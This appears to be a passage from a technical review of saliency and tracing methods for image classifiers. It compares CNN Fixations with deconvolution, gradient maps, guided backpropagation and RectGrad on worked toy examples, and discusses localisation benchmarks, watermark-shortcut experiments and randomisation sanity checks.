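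The retrained networks are only partly reassuring for someone who wants to explain an existing image classifier, because Cammarata found that the original design still produces messy deep layers. A trace back through GoogLeNet crosses those layers first.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied only language models. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. A backward trace can handle a neuron like this, with unrelated triggers but a single effect, because the activations for a given input show which trigger was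 present.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. If image networks work the same way, a path with one neuron per layer will miss most of the evidence, even if every neuron on it has a clear meaning.

The number of neurons can be a problem even if each one is easy to describe. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, though some have several roles.

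inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (here a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, far more than anyone could read through to understand one prediction.

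## How the trace differs from deconvolution and gradient maps

Deconvolution and gradient maps both date from 2013, four years before *CNN Fixations*, and they also carry a signal from a chosen neuron back to the image. They use the same weights as a trace, but they add up the signals that meet at a neuron, while a trace follows only selected neurons. Mopuri and colleagues consider it an advantage that tracing needs no gradients. How much this matters depends on what the older methods compute.

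### Deconvolution

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what neurons in the middle of a network respond to. Their program runs an image through the network, picks one activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. It then repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

1. Undo the pooling. During the forward pass, the program records the position of the maximum in each window, called a switch. On the way back, it puts the signal at that position and zeros everywhere else in the window.
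2. Apply ReLU to the signal. Forward activations are never negative, so Zeiler and Fergus require the same of their reconstruction.
3. Apply the transposed filters. Each value in the signal stamps a copy of the filter, multiplied by that value, onto the patch the neuron covered. Where copies overlap, the program adds them.

In the textbook example from the opening section, the filter with the rows (0, 1) and (2, 3) produced the activations 19, 25, 37 and 43, and max pooling kept the 43 at the lower right. Deconvolution puts the 43 back in that position and multiplies it by each filter weight, which gives the four pixels under the filter the values 0, 43, 86 and 129. The contributions of the same pixels are 0, 5, 14 and 24, which add up to 43, because each weight is multiplied by the pixel's value instead of by the activation passed down. Any other patch that gave 43 in that corner would therefore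 produce the same deconvolution picture.

Zeiler and Fergus examined channels one at a time, looking at the nine strongest activations of each. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions all showed the grass behind the objects. The method also exposed flaws in the first two layers of an earlier network, and correcting them improved its accuracy.

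However, the class may not depend on what produces a strong activation. When Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the classifier depended on a dog. They explain that the classifier uses several channels, and deconvolving one activation shows only one of them.

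### Gradient maps

Simonyan and colleagues start from the class score. Near a given image, they approximate it by a linear function of the pixels,

S(I) ≈ w·I + b

where w holds the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. To draw the map, they take the absolute value of each derivative and, in a colour image, the largest of the three channels. The brightest pixels are those that need to change least to change the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, but nothing in the definition guarantees it.

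One backward pass computes all the derivatives. In the small network, the pass carries class A's weights of 2, 1 and −1 back to the three neurons, all of which are active. Pixel 1 gets 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, pixel 2 gets 2×1 + 1×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 4, and pixel 3 gets 1×1 = 1. The gradient is (0, 4, 1).

For deconvolution, we can start with a signal of 1 instead of the score of 7, which changes only the scale. ReLU sets the third neuron's −1 to 0, so the signal at the neurons is (2, 1, 0). Pixel 1 gets 2, pixel 2 gets 2 + 1 = 3, and pixel 3 gets 1.

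Simonyan and colleagues prove that deconvolution and the gradient differ only at the ReLU, by comparing them at each kind of layer. At a convolution, the derivative passes back through the same transposed filter that deconvolution uses. At max pooling, a slight change to the largest activation changes the output equally, and a slight change to any other activation has no effect, so the derivative goes to the position stored in the switch. At a ReLU, a slight change gets through only if the neuron is active, so the gradient keeps the signal wherever the forward activation is positive, while deconvolution keeps it wherever the signal being passed back is positive.

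### The ReLU rules in one notation

Let *z* be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, *a* its output, and *R* the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. Each method passes *R* down unchanged if a condition holds and otherwise passes zero. The table also includes two later methods, guided backpropagation and RectGrad, and shows the maps that all four methods produce for the small network.

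| Method | Passes *R* if | Map for class A | Map for class B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | *z* > 0 | 0, 4, 1 | 3.5, −0.5, −1 |
| Deconvolution | *R* > 0 | 2, 3, 1 | 3.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | *z* > 0 and *R* > 0 | 2, 3, 1 | 3.5, 0.5, 0 |
| RectGrad with threshold τ = 0 | *a*×*R* > τ | 4, 3, 3 | 7, 0.5, 0 |

RectGrad's values are on a different scale because its last step multiplies them by the pixel values. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the rules by where their information comes from. The gradient uses the layers below the ReLU, deconvolution uses the layers above it, and guided backpropagation uses both.

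Deconvolution and guided backpropagation agree here only because all three neurons are active. The opening section left out a fourth neuron, the filter (2, −1) at the right position, because ReLU sets it to zero for this image. If we add it back with a weight of 1 to class A, the score, the gradient and the guided map stay the same. But deconvolution sends a signal of 1 through the inactive neuron. This adds 2 to pixel 2 and subtracts 1 from pixel 3, so the map becomes 2, 5, 0 and partly reflects a feature that the network did not find in the image.

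Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, ran into this problem with a network that had no pooling layers and hence no switches. Deconvolution from its higher layers gave no recognisable structure. They explain that higher layers respond to many variants of a pattern, so a reconstruction needs some information from the particular image. Deconvolution without switches uses no such information. The small network has no pooling either, and its deconvolution map for class A is 2, 3, 1 for every image.

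Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation as a remedy, which gets this information from the forward ReLUs. To compare it with deconvolution, they inserted pooling layers into the trained network so that deconvolution would have switches. Guided backpropagation still gave sharper pictures. Because that network had been trained without pooling, they repeated the comparison on one trained with it and got the same result.

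Springenberg and colleagues judged sharpness by eye, and a sharper picture is not necessarily a better explanation. They also point out that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attribute the sharpness partly to the condition *R* > 0, and show that this condition can make the map a partial copy of the input image.

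### The class score as a sum over paths

To compare these maps with a trace, we can write the earlier sum over paths as a formula. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat each ReLU as a gate *G*, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. The neuron's activation is then *z*×*G*. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the class score is

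S = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*G*ⱼ (Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ) = Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ*w*ⱼᵢ*G*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*, *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight from pixel *i* to neuron *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the weight from neuron *j* to the class. Each term on the right belongs to one path from a pixel through a neuron to the class. In a deeper network, each additional layer adds a weight and a gate to the product.

The number of paths is the number of pixels multiplied by the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The small network has 3×3 = 9 paths, but three contain a weight of zero, which leaves six. A fully connected network with 1,000 pixels and four hidden layers of 100 neurons has 100 billion paths.

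For small changes to the image, the gates stay as they are. The derivative of the score with respect to pixel *i* is then the formula above without the pixel value:

∂S/∂*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*G*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Multiplying this by *x*ᵢ gives the sum of all paths that start at pixel *i*. The values in the resulting map, called gradient times input, therefore add up to the class score. Max pooling fits the same formula because it acts as another set of gates that open only for the largest activation in each window.

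A trace keeps some of these paths and marks the pixels where they start, without adding up their values.

### Where the paths cancel

For class A, gradient times input is (0, 4, 3). A greedy trace marks pixel 1, but here that pixel scores 0 because its two paths contribute 4 and −4, which cancel. Pixel 2 scores highest, although none of its three paths contributes more than 2. A rule that selects pixels by a single strong path will miss a pixel like this, which supports the class through several weaker paths.

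The zero for pixel 1 holds only while the gates stay the same. If the pixel darkens from 2 to 0.5, the score remains 7, because the first neuron's positive contribution and the third neuron's negative contribution shrink by the same amount. At 0.5 the third neuron switches off, and any further darkening lowers the score, which reaches 6 when the pixel is at 0. Setting pixel 2 to 0 lowers the score by 4, and setting pixel 3 to 0 lowers it by 3. So the trace leads to the pixel whose removal lowers the score least, though removing it still lowers the score by 1, which neither the gradient nor gradient times input shows.

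Lim and colleagues use a similar case to argue for selecting paths. Their toy network has inputs of 1 and 4 and an output of 3. The second input raises the output along one path and lowers it equally along another, so its gradient is zero. They call the zero gradient an inconsistent explanation and prefer to keep only the path that supports the predicted class, so that the second input counts as evidence for that class.

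Each explanation correctly describes the effect of a different change to the input. Raising the second input from 4 to 4.5 leaves the output at 3, as the gradient predicts. Setting it to 0 closes the gates on both paths and lowers the output to 1, so the input does support the prediction in that sense. When paths cancel for the current image, the gradient can therefore miss a dependence that appears under a larger change. But the supporting path alone doesn't show how large that dependence is, as pixel 1 illustrates.

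Selecting paths also lets the user split an explanation into parts. Lim and colleagues started a separate set of paths from each important neuron in the last hidden layer. For a photograph of a fox, one set marked the eyes and another marked an ear, whereas a gradient map would have merged them. When a network labelled a photograph of a mantis as a prison, the paths for "prison" led to a background that resembled bars. These examples were hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how often the paths separate an image into meaningful parts.

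### RectGrad

RectGrad is the method most like a trace, because it applies a threshold to the product of activation and gradient at every layer. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* to remove the scattered specks that make gradient maps hard to read. They argue that signals from neurons responding to irrelevant background also pass through ReLU, and that the backward pass then amplifies these signals from layer to layer. In their comparisons, filtering at every layer removed more of the noise than hiding the low values in a finished gradient map.

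As evidence, they replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a patch of random values. The patch carried no information about the class, but the trained network's gradient maps still marked it. Kim, Seo and colleagues call such maps untruthful. But a useless patch can still influence the score, and a nonzero gradient means that changing the patch would change the score. The experiment shows that the map marks something the network ought to ignore, but not that the network does ignore it.

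To justify multiplying activation by gradient, the paper compares four ways of selecting a single neuron. In its example, four neurons have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and weights 1, 10, −100 and 1,000.

| Quantity to maximise | Neuron selected | Its contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | First | 3 |
| Gradient | Fourth | 0 |
| Size of activation times gradient, ignoring the sign | Third | −100 |
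| Activation times gradient | Second | 20 |

In the example, selecting by activation picks a neuron that hardly affects the class score, and selecting by gradient picks one that isn't active. Kim, Seo and colleagues use the signed product of activation and gradient because they want the evidence for the class. The map therefore leaves out the −100 effect, by far the largest in the example.

In the layer just below the class score, the signed product is exactly a neuron's contribution to that score. For class A in the small network, the products are 6, 4 and −3. In lower layers, the product measures what a neuron adds to the class score along all the paths the program has kept so far. *CNN Fixations* doesn't take this into account.

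With a threshold of 0, RectGrad keeps the first and second neurons and gives the map 4, 3, 3. Kim, Seo and colleagues prove that RectGrad with this threshold always gives the same map as guided backpropagation multiplied by the pixel values, with negative results set to zero. With a threshold of 5, RectGrad keeps only the first neuron and gives the map 4, 2, 0, where 4 and 2 are the values of the two paths through that neuron. A trace that kept the same neuron and then all its positive contributors would mark the same two pixels but would not give their values.

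RectGrad also makes the same mistake as the trace with pixel 1. It drops the third neuron, which carries the −4 that cancels this pixel's support. The map at threshold 0 therefore adds up to 10, although the score is 7.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) uses this kind of increase to define a family of methods that includes guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the sharing rule of Excitation Backprop. Each method inserts a filter into the gradient calculation, and the filter is supposed to raise the total of signal times activation above what the plain gradient gives. In the small network, RectGrad's filter does this at a threshold of 0. At a threshold of 5, it removes more support (4) than opposition (3), so the total is 6 instead of 7. The claim that RectGrad belongs to the family is therefore not true for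 every threshold.

Kim, Seo and colleagues set the threshold as a percentile of the products in each layer. For photographs of butterflies, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations are zero. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass, and above the 95th they showed mainly the spots on its wing. The user therefore has to decide how much to keep, as with a trace.

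A percentile compares all the neurons in a layer, so a weakly represented object can disappear from the map because another object elsewhere in the image has larger products. This can't happen in the convolutional part of *CNN Fixations*, where each winner leads to some neuron below.

### Which pixel value counts as zero

Gradient times input and RectGrad both multiply by the pixel values as their last step, so a pixel with the value zero gets no attribution, however strongly the score depends on it. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) identifies this step as the source of RectGrad's bias against one point on the colour scale, gives great grey owls as an example, and proposes dropping the multiplication.

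The colour with the value zero depends on how the programmer prepares the images. If we subtract 2 from every pixel in the small network's input, the input becomes (0, −1, 1). Giving the three neurons biases of 4, 4 and 2 compensates for this, so all activations and both class scores stay the same.

The gradient for class A also stays at (0, 4, 1). But gradient times input changes from (0, 4, 3) to (0, −4, 1), which adds up to −3. The remaining 10 comes from the biases, which don't belong to any pixel. Pixel 2 used to have the largest positive contribution to class A and now has the only negative one, even though the picture and the network's answer are the same.

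A trace by contribution has this problem too. If it keeps all positive contributors, it marks all three pixels before the change and only pixel 3 afterwards. *CNN Fixations* avoids this in the lowest layer because it keeps the winner's position and ignores the colour channel, so the pixel values don't affect where the dot lands. Above the first ReLU, the choice of zero is less arbitrary because a neuron with an activation of zero passes nothing on.

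The formula for the sum over paths leaves out biases, as Zheng and colleagues do, because the backward methods they study don't use them. Lim and colleagues add the bias terms back, which makes the sum exact, but part of the score still can't be assigned to any location in the image.

### What it means to trace without gradients

Mopuri and colleagues are literally right that tracing needs no gradients. Their program never computes a derivative, so it can work with any software that gives access to the weights and activations.

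But the trace also uses nearly all the information in a ReLU network's derivative. If a neuron feeds the sum in the layer above, the derivative of that sum with respect to the neuron's activation is the connecting weight. Across a single layer, contribution is therefore gradient times input. Lim and colleagues' program obtains the weights between layers by computing gradients. The switch in deconvolution, the derivative of max pooling and the pooling rule in *CNN Fixations* all lead to the same position.

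| | Gradient map | Deconvolution | *CNN Fixations* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Multiplied along each path | Multiplied along each path | Used to select neurons |
| Whether a neuron was active | Used | Not used at the ReLU | Used through the activation |
| How active it was | Not used | Used only for the starting neuron | Used to choose channels and pooling positions |
| Pooling positions | Used | Used | Used |
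| Negative signals or contributions | Kept | Dropped at every ReLU | Dropped in fully connected layers, counted within channels in convolutional layers |
| Paths that meet | Added | Added | Merged into one dot |

In the fully connected layers, *CNN Fixations* is similar to guided backpropagation. Both keep a neuron only if it is active and contributes positively to a neuron above it. They can give different results when a neuron feeds several winners. Suppose it has a weight of 1 to one winner and −5 to another, and both winners carry a signal of 1. Guided backpropagation adds the weights, gets −4 and drops the neuron. *CNN Fixations* keeps it because one positive contribution is enough.

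Grün and colleagues group together methods that start from a chosen activation and work out, layer by layer, how much each lower unit contributed to it. By this definition, the two methods belong to the same family. The trace differs by selecting neurons and merging paths. It misses the cancellation at pixel 1 for this reason, not because it avoids derivatives.

Derivatives would even help in the captioning program's LSTM. There, a neuron that opens the input gate counts as support in the trace, whether the new content is positive or negative. The derivative of the memory with respect to that gate equals the new content, so a gradient has the correct sign.

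## Turning the trace into a map and scoring it against objects

A finished trace is a list of pixel positions. The program has to turn this list into a region before anyone can compare it with an object that people have marked. The conversion has its own settings, which affect the scores.

### From dots to a heat map or a box

Mopuri and colleagues first remove isolated dots. They draw a circle around each dot and delete the dot if fewer than 5% of all dots lie inside the circle. The radius is 9 to 11% of the image diagonal (29 to 35 pixels on a 224 by 224 image), depending on the network.

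For a heat map, the program then blurs the remaining dots with a Gaussian, so places with many dots become bright. For a box, it fits a rectangle around the remaining dots. A single stray dot can make this rectangle much too large. Suppose the dots fill an object of 100 by 100 pixels, and one more dot lies 60 pixels past its right edge and 60 pixels below its bottom edge. A rectangle around all of them measures 160 by 160, and its intersection over union with the object is only 0.39.

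The 5% limit is fairly strict. On a square image, a circle with the smaller radius covers about 5% of the area, so if dots were spread evenly over the image, each circle would contain about 5% of them, which is the limit. With the larger radius, the circle covers 7.6%, and the rule deletes dots wherever they are less than about two thirds as dense as the average.

It can also delete evidence. Suppose a network recognises a tennis player partly by the ball, and a trace puts 960 dots on the player and 40 on the ball. If the ball is far enough from the player, each circle around it contains at most 4% of the dots, so the ball disappears from the map. The box then fits the player better, but the map no longer shows that the network used the ball.

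Mopuri and colleagues say their method has no hyperparameters, but this applies only to the trace from the output back to the image. The finished map has at least three (the percentage, the radius and the width of the blur), and one of their experiments adds a brightness threshold. They chose the percentage and the radius on a separate set of images. The methods they compared it with also need a threshold, so this isn't an unfair advantage, but the scores measure the trace and the post-processing together.

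### Boxes on ImageNet

The main test used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. A box counts as correct if the network predicted the right class and its intersection over union with the marked box is at least 0.5. The table gives the percentage of errors, so lower is better.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 65.17 | 61.12 | 61.31 | 57.97 | 67.49 |
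| CAM | 67.19 (retrained) | 57.20 (retrained) | 60.09 | 48.34 | 55.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 71.16 | 56.51 | 74.26 | 64.84 | 75.29 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 72.31 | 64.18 | 69.25 | 65.94 | 64.97 |
| *CNN Fixations* | 65.70 | 55.22 | 57.53 | 54.31 | 56.72 |

CAM (class activation mapping, the class-weighted sum of the last convolutional channels) works only if the network averages each channel just before the final layer. AlexNet and VGG-16 don't, so they had to be modified and retrained for CAM, which lost 8.5% of classification accuracy for AlexNet and 2.2% for VGG-16. This evaluation counts a wrong class as an error, so CAM's numbers for these two networks aren't comparable with the rest.

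*CNN Fixations* has the lowest error on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. CAM beats it by 6 percentage points on ResNet-101 and by 1.4 on DenseNet-121, and the plain gradient map beats it by half a point on AlexNet. Mopuri and colleagues reasonably stress consistency, since their method comes first or second on all five networks, while Grad-CAM is close to the best on VGG-16 and the worst on GoogLeNet. The gap on ResNet-101 may have to do with the skip connections, where the trace discards the smaller branch at every block. CAM uses only the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't have to trace back through them.

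Another test used the networks to find objects in the VOC07 photographs, whose categories differ from those the networks were trained on. With one box per image, *CNN Fixations* reached a mean recall of 0.32 and a mean precision of 0.36, the same as the gradient map.

### Different rules in different papers

The table contains only the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which subtracts the map for "not this class". Zhang and colleagues had already found that this version produces poor bounding boxes, because it tends to leave out most of the object. On GoogLeNet its error was 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain version and 41.6% for the gradient map. The contrastive map had this error even at the best threshold they found for it, zero, where the box takes in every pixel with a positive value.

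So Mopuri and colleagues compared their method with the wrong version for this task. The two papers use different rules, so 38.7 and 57.53 don't show that the plain version is far better. Zhang and colleagues give the program the correct label, while Mopuri and colleagues also require the network to predict it. CAM on GoogLeNet, for example, has an error of 48.1% under the first rule and 60.09% under the second.

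We can make a rough conversion with the three methods that both papers tested on GoogLeNet. Their success rates under the stricter rule were between 66% and 77% of their rates under the looser one. The same reduction would give the plain version an error of about 53 to 59%. The 57.53% error of *CNN Fixations* is within that range, so the published numbers don't show which of the two is better.

Biparva and Tsotsos also supply the label. STNet's error on GoogLeNet is 38.6%, which they present as an improvement on the 38.7% of plain Excitation Backprop. The difference is about 50 images out of 50,000. STNet also widens each box by half the size of the receptive field at the layer where the trace stops, so part of its score comes from the padding. Its result is more impressive on AlexNet, where its error is 40.3%, compared with 49.6% for an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the network's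 activations to favour the chosen class.

### Pixels instead of boxes

A box is a poor test of a map's shape. For a finer comparison, Mopuri and colleagues used Graz-2, a collection of photographs of bikes, cars and people with 150 test images per class. They retrained the last layer of VGG-16 for the three classes and measured per-pixel precision at the point where it equals recall.

| Method | Bike | Car | Person | Mean |
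| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 39.51 | 28.50 | 42.64 | 36.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 65.70 | 56.58 | 57.98 | 60.09 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 61.84 | 46.82 | 44.02 | 50.89 |
| *CNN Fixations* | 71.21 | 62.15 | 61.27 | 64.88 |

Here the trace scores highest in every class. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to resolution, because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid and loses the outline of the object. Resolution can't explain the gradient map's low score, because that map has full resolution and still comes last, 28 points behind the trace. Its scattered specks can be enough for a good box, but they leave most of a bike unmarked. The traced dots were blurred into a continuous area before scoring, and the paper describes no such step for the gradient map, so the blur may account for some of the 28-point gap.

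### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that depends less on thresholds and boxes. Their pointing game, which they also used to test normalisation, counts a hit if the map's brightest point lies on the named object or within 15 pixels of it. The score is the average hit rate over all categories. *CNN Fixations* produces a set of equal dots with no brightest point, so the dots had to be blurred before they could be scored this way.

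The photographs came from VOC07 and from COCO, which has 80 categories and more crowded scenes. The table gives the hit rates for GoogLeNet in percent. The last column covers the difficult COCO images, which have small objects and at least one other category.

| Method | VOC07 | COCO | COCO, difficult images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
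| LRP | 72.8 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Gradient map | 79.3 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Plain Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The contrastive version was among the worst methods at drawing boxes around objects but clearly the best at pointing to them. A map that covers only a dog's face shows where the dog is but not how far it extends, so which method "localises best" depends on which of these the user wants to know.

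Always pointing at the centre of the image, as in the first row, scores 69.5% on VOC07 because people tend to photograph things in the middle. On an older network similar to AlexNet, LRP scored 68.1%, slightly below the centre's score. The gradient map's 79.3% covers only about a third of the distance between the centre's score and 100%.

### Why a map on the object can still be wrong

The centre of the image hits the object in more than two thirds of cases on VOC07, but it is the same for every network, trained or untrained, so it explains nothing about any of them. Localisation compares a map with what people marked, and the annotators had no way of knowing what the network's output depends on.

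The small network shows how much the two can differ. Suppose class A is "dog", pixel 1 shows the dog, and pixels 2 and 3 show the lawn. A trace that keeps one winner per step marks only pixel 1, so it localises the dog perfectly. Gradient times input marks only the lawn, so its localisation score is zero. But removing the dog's pixel lowers the score for "dog" only from 7 to 6, as we saw earlier, while setting both lawn pixels to 0 lowers it to 0, and class B wins with 7. The network recognises dogs by the lawn, yet the map that omits the lawn gets the higher localisation score.

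Conversely, a map can correctly show what the network used and still count as an error. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sink, the map pointed at the tap. They list this as a failure and explain that the two often appear together in photographs. If the network did learn to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was right. In a similar case, another classifier's map for the word "father" lay mostly on the child, but they took this as a hint of what the classifier had learned. Mopuri and colleagues show photographs that VGG-16 labelled "loafer" or "macaque" when the official label was something else. The loafer and the macaque were in the pictures, and the dots lay on them, but the ImageNet test counts all such images as errors.

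Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, measured both localisation and dependence in the same networks. They added a fixed rule based on Conway's Game of Life to each layer and compared the modified networks with ordinary ones on images of handwritten digits. For each image they computed a gradient map. They then replaced either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random noise and measured accuracy.

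| Network | Gradient per pixel, digit compared with background | Accuracy without noise | Noise on the digit | Noise on the background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary convolutional | about 3 times | 99.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Convolutional with the rule | about 13 times | 98.8% | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Fully connected with the rule | about 5 times | 96.5% | 85.3% | 79.8% |

In all three networks, the gradient map was stronger on the digit in every image, but noise on the digit did more harm only in the second. The third network's map is better localised than the first's, but Cohen and Gilmore traced that advantage to the rule. When they blocked the part of the gradient that runs through the rule, the rest nearly vanished. The map therefore shows a sensitivity that they built in and that depends little on the learned weights.

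The networks saw nothing like noise on a black background in training, so the loss of accuracy partly measures how badly they handle unfamiliar images. The background next to a stroke is also part of a digit's shape, since filling in the gaps of a 3 can make it look like an 8. The ordinary network was still 86.2% accurate when the noise stayed at least three pixels away from the digit. The experiment also used gradient maps rather than traces. Even so, all three networks would have passed a test that checked only whether the map puts more weight on the digit than on the background.

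### Planting a cue that the network must use

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary photographs have no correct map to compare with. If a species of bird appears only in front of trees, the network may use the trees, so an outline of the bird would be the wrong answer. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore built images in which the background can't help the network identify the class. Each shows one of six shapes, such as a filled circle or an empty triangle, at a random place on a busy background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on new ones, so a map that marks the background is clearly wrong.

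This removes much of the main objection to localisation, but a network may still need only one corner to tell a triangle from a circle. Domeniconi and colleagues compare each map with the whole shape by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. A map that marks only the tenth of the shape the network relies on would score about 0.32, even though it might be the most faithful map possible.

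Other researchers add a shortcut to the training images and check whether the map highlights it. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every training image of a car, but not in the images of cats. The reader then counts how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the square.

A stronger design varies how much the shortcut helps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) does this with a watermark and a classifier for zebras and horses. When all the zebra images had the watermark, the network used nothing else. It classified every watermarked test image correctly and called every animal in the clean ones a horse. When a quarter of the images had the watermark, removing it changed the accuracy by only 3.6%. But LRP already ranked the watermark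 around second among twelve parts of the image, and its rank hardly rose as the share of watermarked images grew.

The paper takes this as a success, because the maps revealed the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy. It also means that we can infer little from the rank about how strongly the network relies on the watermark. The watermark may instead rank high simply because it stands out. To rule this out, we need a network for which the watermark was useless.

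Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran that control. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information, and in the third it never appeared. Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

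The maps barely reflected this. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including deconvolution and two variants of LRP. When a test image had the watermark, the area under it received about twice the average importance, whichever way the network had been trained. Without the watermark, the same area received about average importance. The watermark's presence in the image explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (one variant of LRP) of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained 2 to 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

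This undermines a well-known success of such maps. In 2019, researchers using LRP found that a classifier's maps highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than the other, and concluded that the classifier relied on it. Clark and colleagues say the maps would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

Their standard is stricter than faithfulness, though, because they ask whether the highlighted area was informative about the class. A network can depend on something uninformative, for instance when it has to subtract a watermark to recognize the dog beneath it. Even networks trained without the watermark did somewhat worse when it appeared (0.87 instead of 0.90), so it affected their output, and some importance there was justified. The maps also showed only the size of each value, not its sign. The experiment does show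 that a bright watermark on one of these maps isn't proof of a learned shortcut.

Clark and colleagues did not test a hard trace. It could well have the same problem, since it follows the largest activation in every pooling window, and sharp edges tend to produce large activations. The test would be easy to repeat by training one network with an informative watermark and another with a useless one, then counting the dots that land on the watermark in each.

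*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures how much importance a method gives to the real content instead of the cue. It adds a block of solid colour, one colour per class, to a growing share of the training images and trains a new classifier for each share. As the share grows, the classifiers rely more on the block and their accuracy on clean images falls, so a good method should give less importance to the real content. But the reported correlations cover only four shares, and with so few points even a correlation of 0.9 could easily arise by chance.

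A planted patch is also an unusually simple cue. Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of planting a hidden trigger that makes a network give a label of the attacker's choice. A plain patch by itself produced the same decision as the whole image, but when the trigger slightly warped the picture, the decision also depended on what the picture showed. Tests built on patches cover only cues that work alone, so a method that finds every planted square may still fail on a cue that works only in combination with the rest of the image.

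## Checking whether the map changes with the weights and the class

In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the maps hardly depended on what the networks had learned. A user can check for this problem without planting anything in the training images. In a randomisation test, the user replaces trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map stays the same, it probably doesn't show what the network learned. In a class-change test, the user draws the map for another class without changing the network. If the map stays the same, it doesn't show why the network chose one class over another.

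We can do the class-change test on the small network by hand. The table compares the maps for classes A and B by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps differ only in brightness, 0 if they don't overlap, and negative if they mostly have opposite signs.

| Method | Map for A | Map for B | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0, 4, 1 | 3.5, −0.5, −1 | −0.20 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0 |
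| Guided backpropagation | 2, 3, 1 | 3.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.64 |
| *CNN Fixations* | pixels 1 and 2 | pixel 1 | 0.71 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.79 |
| Trace with one winner per step | pixel 1 | pixel 1 | 1 |

The trace that keeps only the largest contributor at each step fails, because the first neuron contributes most to both classes. The other methods pass to varying degrees, but this network is so shallow that the test is too easy for some of them.

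### Randomising a trained network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the randomisation test for attribution maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). For ImageNet photographs, they used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and adding one block at a time until no trained weights were left. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised single layers, leaving the rest trained, and repeated the tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing.

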